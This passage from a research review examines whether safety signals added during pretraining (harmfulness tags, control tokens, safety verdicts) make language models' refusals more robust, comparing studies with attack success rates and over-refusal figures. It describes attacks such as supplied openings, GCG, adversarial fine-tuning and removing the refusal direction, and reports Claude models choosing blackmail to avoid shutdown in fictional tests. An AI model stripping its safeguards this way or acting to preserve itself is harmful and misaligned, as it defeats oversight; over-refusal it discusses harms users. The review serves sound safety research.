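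*Alignment Pretraining* comes closer to this for a different kind of safety, the choices a model makes when it answers as an AI assistant in high-stakes scenarios. The researchers added stories about well-behaved AI systems, using either about 5.5 billion tokens throughout training or about 0.5 billion in the final 1%. In base models, the late stories had the larger effect. After post-training, models trained with stories throughout chose the harmful option 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models trained with late stories, so the late stories were nearly as effective with less than a tenth of the tokens. The researchers did not measure linear separability, so their results don't show whether early exposure makes a concept easier to read from the model.

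### Recognising harm and refusing

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that later layers may never use the information a probe detects. Amnesic probing is a stronger test, which removes that information and measures whether behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), early work with this method found that a probe's performance need not match the information's importance for the task.

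For harmful requests, there is direct evidence that recognition and action can come apart. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction in the activations for harmfulness and a different one for refusal. Their forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, describes how they located them. A chat model's prompt ends with a few fixed tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. At the last token of the user's own instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last fixed token, they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions at the earlier position:

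$$v_{\text{harm}} = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Steering a harmless request along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make the model refuse, so refusals alone do not show that the two directions represent different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answered "No" for a harmless request. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

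Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on its representation of harmfulness. A probe could therefore separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, even in a model that fulfils both.

Mishra and colleagues confirmed the distinction by comparing models that refused different prompts. A score based on a model's activations tended to follow that model's own refusal decision at the last fixed token, but hardly did at the end of the instruction. They also found that Latent Guard, a monitor built from the harmfulness representation, did worse than the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 on the reworded prompts in all 15 models. Zhao and colleagues, who built Latent Guard, had reported that it was as good as or better than Llama Guard 3. Among 38 ways of reading the activations,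 those largely independent of the refusal decision caught about as many harmful prompts as the model's own refusals, or fewer, at the same rate of false alarms.

Ordinary pretraining already makes plainly malicious requests easy to recognise. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) found that simple classifiers could tell malicious from normal prompts with close to 100% accuracy, whether or not the model had safety training. So a lack of readable information is unlikely to be why base models comply with such requests. Tags might still help with subtler harm, where models have more to learn.

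Other work suggests that the link between recognising harm and refusing needs its own training. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that a stronger harmfulness signal produces a stronger refusal signal. Of the seven methods compared, it best balanced robustness, ability and willingness to answer harmless requests. Li and colleagues' safety verdicts build a similar link into the pretraining corpus, but SafeLM's tag does not.

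*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that refusal depends on the model's representation of harm, while its moral judgements draw on a wider range of moral content. The moral lessons in a curated corpus could therefore improve those judgements without making refusals more reliable. However, none of these studies of refusal varied the pretraining data, and tags or moral lessons might strengthen the connection between the model's moral concepts and its refusals.

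### Whether a few labels would be enough

Better separability could still save effort in post-training. If a model already represents harm clearly, it might learn what to refuse from a few example refusals, or from examples chosen by an unreliable classifier. Sam and colleagues did not test this, because they gave every model the same post-training. No published experiment appears to have varied both the safety data in pretraining and the number or quality of labels in post-training.

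The idea has its clearest support in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of how strong models learn from the imperfect labels of weaker ones. It measures success as the share of the possible improvement that the strong model achieves, called the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

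If the weak model is 60% accurate, and the strong model reaches 70% with weak labels and 80% with correct ones, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. In one task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer. The strong models were first trained on the responses as plain text, without the preferences, to make the relevant concepts more prominent. This raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. Pretraining on curated safety data might similarly prepare a model for refusals.

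The same study also found that fine-tuning on weak labels can make a concept more linearly separable. On a set of language tasks, a linear probe trained with correct labels was 72% accurate, and full fine-tuning with correct labels reached 82%. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels before training the probe raised the probe's accuracy to 78%. Fine-tuning can therefore produce linear separability, so a model may not need much of it beforehand.

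In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of partly trained versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo. Strong models began to outperform their weak supervisors only after enough pretraining, and this success correlated with how linearly the strong models represented concepts. But many abilities improve during pretraining, and any of them could explain the correlation.

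Their mathematical model suggests why extra separability might bring limited benefits. Pretraining has to bring the model's internal direction close enough to the correct concept for weak labels to move it the rest of the way. After that, errors in the labels limit further progress. If ordinary pretraining already brings the direction for harmfulness that close, tags would add little.

For plain requests, few labels are needed anyway. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the fine-tuning data and were often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization beyond Accuracy* (2024) reports that small models trained on imperfect safety labels outperformed the models that supplied them, though not models trained on correct labels. These results came from ordinary pretraining, so a test of tags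 has to include harder conditions. It could work as follows:

1. Pretrain one model on ordinary text, one on the same text with harmfulness tags, and one with equally many tags in random places. The random tags show whether any benefit comes from the information about harm.
2. Measure linear separability in the middle layers, using human labels and texts with misleading wording.
3. Post-train copies of each model on the same harmless dialogues plus 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 refusals. For some copies, let a weak classifier decide which requests to refuse, so that some labels are wrong.
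4. With ordinary decoding, measure the attack success rate (ASR) on plain requests, with supplied openings and after benign fine-tuning. Also count refusals of harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would have an ASR of zero.
5. Find the smallest number of refusals, $N$, that brings each model's ASR below a fixed level such as 10%.

The saving from tags is then

$$\frac{N_{\text{ordinary}}}{N_{\text{tagged}}}$$

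If the ordinary model needs 1,000 refusal examples and the tagged model needs 100, tags reduce the number needed by a factor of ten. To test whether separability causes this reduction, researchers could remove the harmfulness direction from the activations during fine-tuning and see whether the tagged model still needs fewer examples.

The post-training part of the test would take little computation. Sam and colleagues pretrained each model on 32 processors for six to seven days, but fine-tuned one on only four processors in about four hours. Eighty fine-tuning runs would take less than a third of the computation of one pretraining run, so a first version of the test could use the models they have already trained.

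## Whether the same signal works better in pretraining than in fine-tuning

SafeLM kept more of its refusals through benign fine-tuning than an ordinary model did, but it was also trained on different text. To find out whether the stage of training matters, researchers have to give models the same labels at different stages. Three groups have done this, using control tokens, harmfulness tags and safety verdicts. In all three experiments, the models given the labels during pretraining did better, but they were also trained on far more labels, so the timing may not be the reason.

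### Control tokens throughout training or only at the end

The cleanest comparison comes from Korbak and colleagues. They took standard models that had completed 50% or 90% of pretraining and added "good" and "bad" tokens to the rest of the corpus. These models were therefore trained on the same text in the same order as the model that had labels from the start. Korbak and colleagues also chose the learning rate and batch size separately for each fine-tuning run, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the results.

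The personal data score is the number of detected leaks per character of output, so lower is better.

| Tokens without labels | Tokens with labels | Personal data score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| 1.66 billion | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| 2.97 billion | About 0.33 billion | 0.0023 |

The model with labels throughout would produce 1.3 leaks per 1,000 characters of output, compared with 2.3 for the model with labels only at the end.

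The paper's text lists 3.3 billion labelled tokens for the last run, which must be an error. The figure is 300 million in the description of the set-up and 330 million in the captions, and a model that has read 90% of a 3.32-billion-token corpus has only about 330 million tokens left. The paper also describes labels in pretraining as "two to three times more effective" than this last run, but the ratio of the two scores is only 1.8.

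Late labels also did clearly worse on toxicity, but the gap was less clear for Python style. Under adversarial prompts, too, labels throughout training always beat labels on only the last tenth, and usually beat labels on only the last half. On personal data, the attacker needed ten rounds of improving its prompts to bring the model trained with labels throughout to the score a fine-tuned model had after one round.

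The number of labels alone could explain these results. Going from 0.33 to 1.66 billion labelled tokens lowered the personal data score by 0.0005, and adding another 1.66 billion lowered it by another 0.0005. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment is "closely tied to the quantity of human feedback" a model receives. To isolate the effect of timing, they would have needed a model with 0.33 billion labelled tokens spread over all of pretraining.

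Developers usually give fine-tuning a much smaller share of training than this. Korbak and colleagues cite other work in which fine-tuning used between 0.1% and 1.6% of the pretraining budget. If the number of labels is what matters, a normal fine-tuning run with these control tokens would give worse results than those in the last row of the table.

Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which is close to how companies train chat models. They left out the results because they were worse than those from supervised fine-tuning. The comparison therefore shows that control tokens work better when they are used for more of pretraining, but not that they beat well-executed reinforcement learning.

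### Harmfulness tags in pretraining or only in fine-tuning

Maini and colleagues compared a model pretrained with harmfulness tags to one that had ordinary pretraining and was trained on the tags only in supervised fine-tuning. Right after post-training, all their models refused nearly every harmful request. After benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, the attack success rate (ASR) was about 8% for the model pretrained with tags and about 30% for the other.

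They take this as evidence that fine-tuning cannot remove unsafe behaviour that a model learned in pretraining. But the tags may account for only part of the gap. The 8% is almost the same as the 8.4% they report for the complete SafeLM recipe, which also includes the safety datasets and SafeBeam. The 30% model had "standard pretraining", which suggests that it was not trained on any of those datasets.

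If so, the results for tags belong in a table with the results that Maini and colleagues obtained without tags:

| Pretraining data | ASR without tags | ASR with tags | Where the tags were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.8% | About 30% | Fine-tuning only |
| Curated for safety | 20.0% | 8.4% | Pretraining and fine-tuning |

On this reading, tags in fine-tuning lowered the ASR by about 9 points, and tags in both stages, together with SafeBeam, lowered it by 11.6. The stages would then differ by less than 3 points, and most of the gap between 30% and 8% would come from the datasets. Pretraining tags still look better in relative terms, since they removed 58% of the remaining failures, compared with 23% for fine-tuning tags. A model with curated data and tags only in fine-tuning would answer the question, but Maini and colleagues do not report one.

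The model pretrained with tags was also fine-tuned on some tagged responses, so the experiment tests whether tags in pretraining add anything to tags in fine-tuning. It cannot show what tags in pretraining would do alone.

### Safety verdicts in one stage or both

Li and colleagues tested the verdicts of Safety Reflection Pretraining (SRP) in every combination of stages. The table shows attack success rates (ASRs) for models of the same size, trained on the same underlying text.

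| Verdicts in pretraining | Verdicts in post-training | Supplied opening | GCG on DirectHarm4 | GCG on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Yes | No | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| No | Yes | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Adding verdicts only in pretraining did not help, and on AdvBench the resulting model was much easier to attack than one trained without verdicts. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between the two kinds of training data. A model that learns to judge web text and is then fine-tuned on dialogues without verdicts is never trained to write verdicts in dialogues.

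To see how much of the benefit is available without touching the pretraining corpus, one can compare the reduction from post-training alone with the full reduction:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{no verdicts}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{post-training only}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{no verdicts}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{both}}}$$

This share is $(64.2 - 17.7)/(64.2 - 7.5)$, or 82%, for the supplied opening, and 89% and 83% for the two GCG tests. Most of the protection therefore comes from verdicts in post-training. Adding verdicts to pretraining as well removed between 41% and 79% of the remaining successful attacks, which would matter to a company that faces millions of attempts.

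#### Recognising unsafe answers

Li and colleagues also tested how well the models classify responses. Recall is the share of unsafe responses that a model recognises as unsafe, and precision is the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{unsafe responses flagged}}{\text{all unsafe responses}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{unsafe responses flagged}}{\text{all responses flagged}}$$

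The model trained with verdicts in both pretraining and post-training had a recall of 91.2%, compared with 80.4% for the model trained with verdicts only in post-training. Its precision was slightly lower, at 94.9% compared with 97.8%. For every 1,000 unsafe responses, the first model would miss 88 and wrongly flag about 49 safe responses, while the second would miss 196 and wrongly flag about 18.

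Some of the gain in recall could therefore come from the model labelling responses "unsafe" more often. A model trained on verdicts only in post-training could also catch more unsafe responses if its operator lowered the probability threshold for calling a response unsafe. Comparing the models at the same false-alarm rate would show whether early verdicts improve the ability to tell safe responses from unsafe ones, but Li and colleagues did not do this.

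The attacks give some independent support. When an attack succeeded on the model with late verdicts, it was usually because the model had labelled harmful text as safe. The model with verdicts in both stages made this mistake less often and was also less likely to stop writing verdicts under attack.

#### Larger models and a controlled world

Models with early verdicts lost some of their advantage in classification as model size grew from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, but they were still ahead at the largest size. Models with verdicts only in post-training improved quickly with size, perhaps because a larger model needs fewer examples to learn what counts as unsafe.

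If the trend continues, labelling a whole corpus would improve a much larger model's classification only a little. Li and colleagues suggest labelling only a later portion of the corpus, which would cost less and might preserve much of the benefit.

Early verdicts made a bigger difference in MedSafetyWorld, Li and colleagues' artificial world of drugs and side effects. In the single-step version, one fact links a drug or a pair of drugs to an effect, while in the two-step version the model has to connect them through an intermediate change in the body. Li and colleagues attacked each model by starting its answer with either a false "safe" marker or the word "The".

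| Task and supplied opening | ASR, verdicts only in post-training | ASR, verdicts in both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Single step, "safe" marker | 44.2% | 7.6% |
| Single step, "The" | 25.6% | 3.6% |
| Two steps, "safe" marker | 64.2% | 16.8% |
| Two steps, "The" | 2.2% | 0.4% |

A false "safe" marker was the stronger attack in every case. Models that had seen verdicts only in post-training were particularly easy to mislead this way. However, these models have only 135 million parameters, and at that size introducing verdicts late also gave the worst results on real text.

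### What survives further fine-tuning

Li and colleagues fine-tuned their models on GSM8K as a benign test and on harmful requests with harmful answers as an adversarial one. They then measured the attack success rate on the plainly worded requests in DirectHarm4. In the main version of the test, a company offers fine-tuning as a service and keeps control of the model. The company mixes about 30 of the model's original post-training examples into each customer's data. For SRP, it also begins every response with the marker that opens a verdict, so the model has to judge the request first.

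| Model | Company in control? | ASR after benign fine-tuning | ASR after adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | Yes | – | Above 75% |
| SafeLM with SafeBeam | Yes | – | Above 60% |
| SRP | Yes | 0% | 7.0% |
| SRP | No | 20.8% | 79.5% |

With the company in control, the benefit of adding verdicts in pretraining depends on the type of fine-tuning. Models with verdicts only in post-training also withstood benign fine-tuning. Under adversarial fine-tuning, they soon stopped writing verdicts, while models with verdicts in both stages kept writing them for longer. Both groups had the same verdicts in post-training and faced the same attack, so this is the best evidence so far that a signal in pretraining is harder to undo.

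SafeLM's result looks much worse, but it had no verdicts to fall back on.

The last row of the table covers the case where someone downloads SRP and fine-tunes it without the company's two measures. After adversarial fine-tuning, its attack success rate was as high as one would expect from a model with no special pretraining. The variant of SRP with hints did even worse after benign fine-tuning, with its attack success rate rising from 0% to 33.5%.

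In the failures that Li and colleagues examined, the fine-tuned model wrote harmful text without any verdicts. It seems to have lost the habit of judging its output, but may still have been able to do so. The attack success rate is low when the company forces the first marker and adds a few old examples, which also suggests this. These measures help a company running its own model, but they don't stop a person who wants the harmful answer and controls the software.

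Li and colleagues do not report the same test for models given verdicts only in post-training, so it is unknown whether early verdicts at least slow the loss of safety in a downloaded model.

### Removing the refusal direction

Someone with a copy of a model can also weaken its refusals without training it, by editing its activations while it runs. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) tested how well the published SafeLM models withstand an edit that removes a direction associated with refusal. Each model received 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after the edit, and an OpenAI model judged whether each response was a refusal.

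Of the six versions tested, the complete SafeLM recipe held up best, refusing most harmful requests before the edit and nearly as many afterwards. The version with rewritten pages and tags also lost few refusals. The version with rewritten pages but no tags or refusal examples had the highest refusal rate on harmful requests before the edit, but then lost many of those refusals. Models trained on raw data or on only the safest texts also lost refusals.

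Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining several kinds of safety data spreads the relevant information more widely in the model, so a single edit cannot remove it, but they did not measure this spread directly. They also call training on refusals alone the most fragile approach. However, every model they trained on refusals was also trained on rewritten pages, and adding refusals to rewritten pages made the edit less effective.

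With only 50 harmful requests per model, chance could easily shift a refusal rate by 10 points, so the order of the middle versions is uncertain. As in Li and colleagues' tests, a response that is not a refusal may still be useless to an attacker. Qwen3 withstood the edit without special pretraining, losing no refusals, while Llama 3.3 and GLM-4, two widely used open models, did lose refusals.

The study shows that pretraining data can affect how well refusals survive an edit. None of these versions received the safety data in fine-tuning instead, so the study doesn't establish whether it would have worked as well there.

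### More labels and unfamiliar tokens

The comparisons so far favour labels in pretraining, but in all of them the models trained that way also saw more labels, so the benefit may come from the number of labels rather than their timing. Li and colleagues' corpus of 100 billion tokens, with a label at least every 100 words, contains more than half a billion labels, far more than any ordinary post-training dataset. The distinction may not matter to a developer with a fixed corpus, since only pretraining has room for so many labels, but it matters to one who has a finished model and could label more text for a further round of training.

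In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding stories about well-behaved AI systems only in midtraining, the last tenth of training before post-training, gave most of the benefit. This suggests that an early start and a large number of tokens are not always necessary. A developer could try midtraining an existing base model on such stories without repeating the expensive part of its training.

These stories are ordinary documents in ordinary words, whereas a special token introduced in fine-tuning is new to the model. During pretraining, the whole network can adapt its last-layer activations to make the tag easier to predict. In fine-tuning, the tag's weights start from arbitrary values and must work with activations that developed without the tag. For this reason alone, a short run may produce a fragile connection between the tag and those activations, which could have put Maini and colleagues' late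 tags at a disadvantage.

Unfamiliar tokens are less likely to explain the other results. If a sentence has about 25 tokens, even the last tenth of Korbak and colleagues' corpus contains some 13 million labelled sentences, which is plenty for learning two new tokens. SRP's verdicts use the ordinary words "Safe" and "Unsafe", and early verdicts still helped.

### How good the fine-tuning was

A comparison between stages also depends on how the later stage is done. Li and colleagues kept post-training light, using only half of their prepared data, because they feared that heavier post-training would hide the effects of pretraining. This was sensible for detecting an effect of the early verdicts, but the effect could be smaller in a model with the long post-training that companies use.

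In *Alignment Pretraining*, the model given stories about AI systems throughout training chose the harmful option 9% of the time after post-training when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the stages also differed in content, as the researchers acknowledge. The safety data in post-training mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language, while the stories and the test concerned deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour by AI systems. Post-training on the same subjects as the stories might have closed much of the gap.

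Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) show in *Teaching Claude Why* how much the content of fine-tuning data can matter. They tried to stop Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

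| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI also explains its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last dataset, a person has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the examples look quite unlike the test. Yet this dataset matched the larger set of dilemmas similar to the test with 1/28 of the tokens. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit of the model's behaviour.

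The result depended heavily on the quality of the responses. Claude produced the advice by drafting a response and then rewriting it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and act. Without the rewriting, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, barely better than with no extra training.

Training directly on test-like dilemmas generalized less well. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such examples, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A model can thus look safe because its fine-tuning resembled the test. Similarly, SafeLM's competitors looked safe until they were trained on school mathematics.

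Kutasov and colleagues also wrote documents about Claude's constitution, turned each one into a question and answer, and trained separate models on the two formats. The models trained on documents learned the facts better and invented fewer answers, but their advantage was smaller on open-ended questions about values. This training came after ordinary pretraining, so some of the benefit that researchers attribute to training at an early stage may come from using text that looks like pretraining data.

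With a larger set of documents and stories, the rate of blackmail in one test fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was unlikely to undo the improvement. Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues found the largest differences after further fine-tuning on unrelated or harmful data, which Kutasov and colleagues did not try.

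Post-training can also generalise in smaller models. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents searched for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Each training run took about half an hour on one processor. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. An advantage for pretraining would be more convincing if it held against fine-tuning of this quality than if it held only against fine-tuning on a standard set of refusals.

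Success of this kind is not yet typical. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This assessment came seven months later from the company that produced the advice dataset, and it covers more than one set of dilemmas. It is a reason to keep looking for signals that work earlier in training, but it does not show that they would generalise better.

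Training on documents just before post-training has also had mixed results. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about the values they should have, then fine-tuned them identically. The models generalised towards different values, so an earlier stage can affect what a model learns in a later one. But *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites other work in which such effects tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason at length, and in which more realistic tests showed no clear improvement. Training in long reasoning is now a standard part of building a leading model, but the models with control tokens, harmfulness tags and safety verdicts never went through it.

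## Imperfect classifiers, over-refusal and cost

Pretraining corpora are too large for people to read in full, so every method that treats harmful text differently needs a classifier to find it. Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify, which has about 124 million parameters, as many as the models they trained. Li and colleagues used a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters to label text for models of up to 4 billion. Labeling takes computing power, and mistakes in the labels can affect what the trained model writes and refuses.

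### What the classifiers get wrong

Early toxicity classifiers often mistook dialect or the mention of a minority for abuse. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues found that detoxified models got worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority groups. They attributed this to misleading correlations in the toxicity-labeled datasets. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* reported a similar decline the same year.

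Language models can take more context into account, but they also make strange mistakes. For *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues tested several small models as scorers on 128 web pages. The Llama models often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that human reviewers scored 0. Llama-3.1-8B gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure, apparently because the article opened with a joke about the sun destroying the Earth. A small Qwen model gave a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten a 3 for "illegal activity".

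Maini and colleagues chose the larger Qwen2.5-7B and combined it with an embedding classifier. To measure how often the combination gave the right score, they used F1, which balances precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The combination's F1, averaged over the six possible scores, was only 0.36, compared with 0.45 for the best single classifier and 1 for a perfect one. Many of the classification errors make no difference, because pages with scores of 1, 2 and 3 all get the same treatment. Errors matter when a harmless page gets a 1 and is rewritten, or when a page that should get a 3 gets a 4 and becomes a refusal.

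To catch more harmful pages at the cost of more false alarms, Maini and colleagues trained their embedding classifiers with the loss on unsafe examples multiplied by a factor $\lambda$. If a page has a probability $p$ of being unsafe, a well-trained classifier then flags it when

$$\lambda p > 1 - p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

For the larger embedding models, including the published one, $\lambda$ was 100. At that value, a classifier should flag any page that is more than about 1% likely to be unsafe.

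Some false alarms come from the definition of harm. The scoring instructions give 2 points for a brief mention of political or religious beliefs, so even a classifier that followed them perfectly would send such a page for rewriting. The training examples could also recreate the problem that Xu and colleagues described. Maini and colleagues added 3,000 toxic statements from ToxiGen but do not mention adding any of its harmless statements about the same minority groups. The classifier could therefore learn to treat the mention of a minority as a sign of harm. Maini and colleagues do not report its accuracy by dialect or by the group a text mentions. All their accuracy figures measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini, so GPT-4o-mini's mistakes count as correct answers.

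A guard model's accuracy also depends on its size and the language of the text. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the 0.6-billion-parameter guard that Li and colleagues used averaged 74.8 on tests with prompts in several languages, compared with 81.6 for the 4-billion-parameter version. Li and colleagues labelled English text, but the small guard would probably make more errors on a multilingual corpus.

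Quality filtering may leave gaps in a corpus before safety labelling begins. Reflection, the company that built the open model Beam, tested text-quality classifiers on a small set of difficult cases, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, for the classifier used to build FineWeb-Edu, and 0.91 for Reflection's own. SafeLM, Mancelle-3B and the models with safety verdicts all trained on FineWeb-Edu, so their training data may have included little good writing about difficult subjects.

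### Whether the model inherits the errors

A model can correct random errors in its training labels but tends to copy systematic ones. Suppose a classifier mislabels a random 10% of sentences. A model that learns to predict the classifier's labels will give "unsafe" a probability of 90% for harmful sentences and 10% for harmless ones. The more likely label is then always correct, so the model is more accurate than the classifier.

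Now suppose the classifier wrongly flags 60% of harmless sentences in a certain dialect. The model will learn that "unsafe" is the likelier label for that dialect, and more training will only make it more certain. Control tokens have a related problem. If 5% of harmless sentences are in the dialect, and the classifier flags 60% of these but only 1% of other harmless sentences, the dialect's share of the text labelled "good" is

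$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.40}{0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0.99} \approx 2.1\%$$

A model that learned this corpus perfectly would write in the dialect less than half as often when given the "good" token.

Real classifiers miss some harmful text and flag some harmless text. The best evidence that a model can outperform its labeller comes from fine-tuning, where small models trained on imperfect safety labels did better than the models that supplied the labels. There is little direct evidence about labels used in pretraining, because Korbak and colleagues and Sam and colleagues tested their models by much the same standard that had produced the labels. Researchers could settle the question by comparing a model with its labeller on human-labelled text, including harmless text in several dialects.

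Training data from a more capable model does not always produce a safer model. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) compares models given extra safety training before fine-tuning, using data written by either the model itself or the far more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average attack success rate (ASR) over nine test sets was 30.3% without the extra training, 26.9% with Sonnet's data and 12.5% with the model's own. For Qwen3-4B, Sonnet's data raised the ASR from 12.1% to 14.9%. This may be because a model learns more easily from text in its own style. But the experiment varied which model wrote the training data, so it does not show that a weak classifier labels text as well as a strong one.

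A second model can catch some of a classifier's errors. To find the token at which a response becomes unsafe, Qwen3Guard's developers cut responses short, had several language models complete them, and used a guard model to judge the results. If enough completions were unsafe, they flagged the last token before the cut as possibly unsafe. But language models can turn a harmless opening into harmful text, so the developers also asked a much larger model whether the text was already unsafe at the cut. The same check could help a developer avoid placing a harmfulness tag before the text becomes harmful.

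Developers can also judge a classifier by how well models trained with it perform. Reflection sorted the same web pages with different quality classifiers and trained models of several sizes on each result. A model trained with a widely used classifier needed about 35% more computation to match one trained with Reflection's own. Developers could compare harm classifiers in a similar way, by training small models on each classifier's labels and measuring how often the models fulfil harmful requests and refuse harmless ones.

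### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal matters because most requests are harmless. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and a model refuses 90% of these and 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 requests, it refuses 90 harmful ones and 198 harmless ones, so more than two thirds of its refusals are mistakes.

Maini and colleagues contradict themselves about over-refusal in SafeLM. They acknowledge "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" in their introduction, but in their results they report no apparent loss of helpfulness and describe SafeLM as more helpful than the standard model on harmless requests that sound harmful.

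The results come from 300 harmless requests in PHTest, a set of questions about controversial or dangerous-sounding subjects. GPT-4o-mini sorted the responses into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals. For example, a response that suggests decorating a piñata instead of smashing it counts as a full refusal. With 300 requests, a measured refusal rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a modest increase in over-refusal, though it could rule out a large one.

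Sam and colleagues tested over-refusal with requests from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They suggest that early training links the tag more closely to truly unsafe text, which lets SafeBeam filter more precisely. That could explain why starting early made answers more helpful under SafeBeam, but not why it also slightly increased refusals, which more precise filtering should reduce.

One possible explanation is that refusals rarely lead to a tag. When a request sounds dangerous, "I can't help with that" may have a lower tag probability than the start of a useful answer, so SafeBeam could favour the refusal. Alpaca is a weak test of this because its requests are mostly ordinary. Running SafeBeam on PHTest for models with different starting times would be a better test.

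Over-refusal may also depend on model size. Early in Beam's development, Reflection increased the size of the model that taught Beam safe behaviour from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, without changing its data or training method. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, but the model became slightly worse at refusing harmful requests. If the same holds for pretraining labels, tests on a model as small as SafeLM could overstate how much over-refusal the labels cause.

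The finished Beam still declined 18.5% of the harmless requests in Reflection's own test, and it refused or redirected 88.9% of the harmful ones. Reinforcement learning for Beam's safety teacher used five harmful tasks for every harmless one. During this training, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3%, but compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. When Reflection then combined this teacher with a more generally capable one, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and compliance with harmless ones rose by 9.9%. A lower attack success rate (ASR) is therefore hard to interpret without the over-refusal rate at the same stage.

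### What labelling costs

Korbak and colleagues argue that scoring a corpus is cheap compared with training on it. A rough calculation shows when this is true. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and reading a token with a finished model takes about two. If a labeller with $n$ parameters scores $U$ tokens, and a model with $N$ parameters trains on $D$ tokens, the cost of labelling relative to training is about

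$$\frac{2nU}{6ND} = \frac{n}{3N} \times \frac{U}{D}$$

The table assumes that the labeller scores each token once and the model trains on it once. These labellers were not used for Beam, but its rows show how much compute they would add for a larger model. The table counts only the 23.4 billion parameters that Beam uses for each token.

| Model | Model size | Labeller size | Labelling cost relative to training |
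|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues' models | 124 million | 124 million | 33% |
| SafeLM | 1.7 billion | 7 billion | 137% |
| Model with safety verdicts | 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 5% |
| Mancelle-3B | 3 billion | 4 billion | 44% |
| Beam, small labeller | 23.4 billion | 0.6 billion | 0.9% |
| Beam, larger labeller | 23.4 billion | 7 billion | 10% |

Labelling therefore takes little compute when the labeller is much smaller than the model, as is normal for a large developer. SafeLM's labelling took substantial compute because its main labeller was four times the model's size, though others can now reuse the labelled data.

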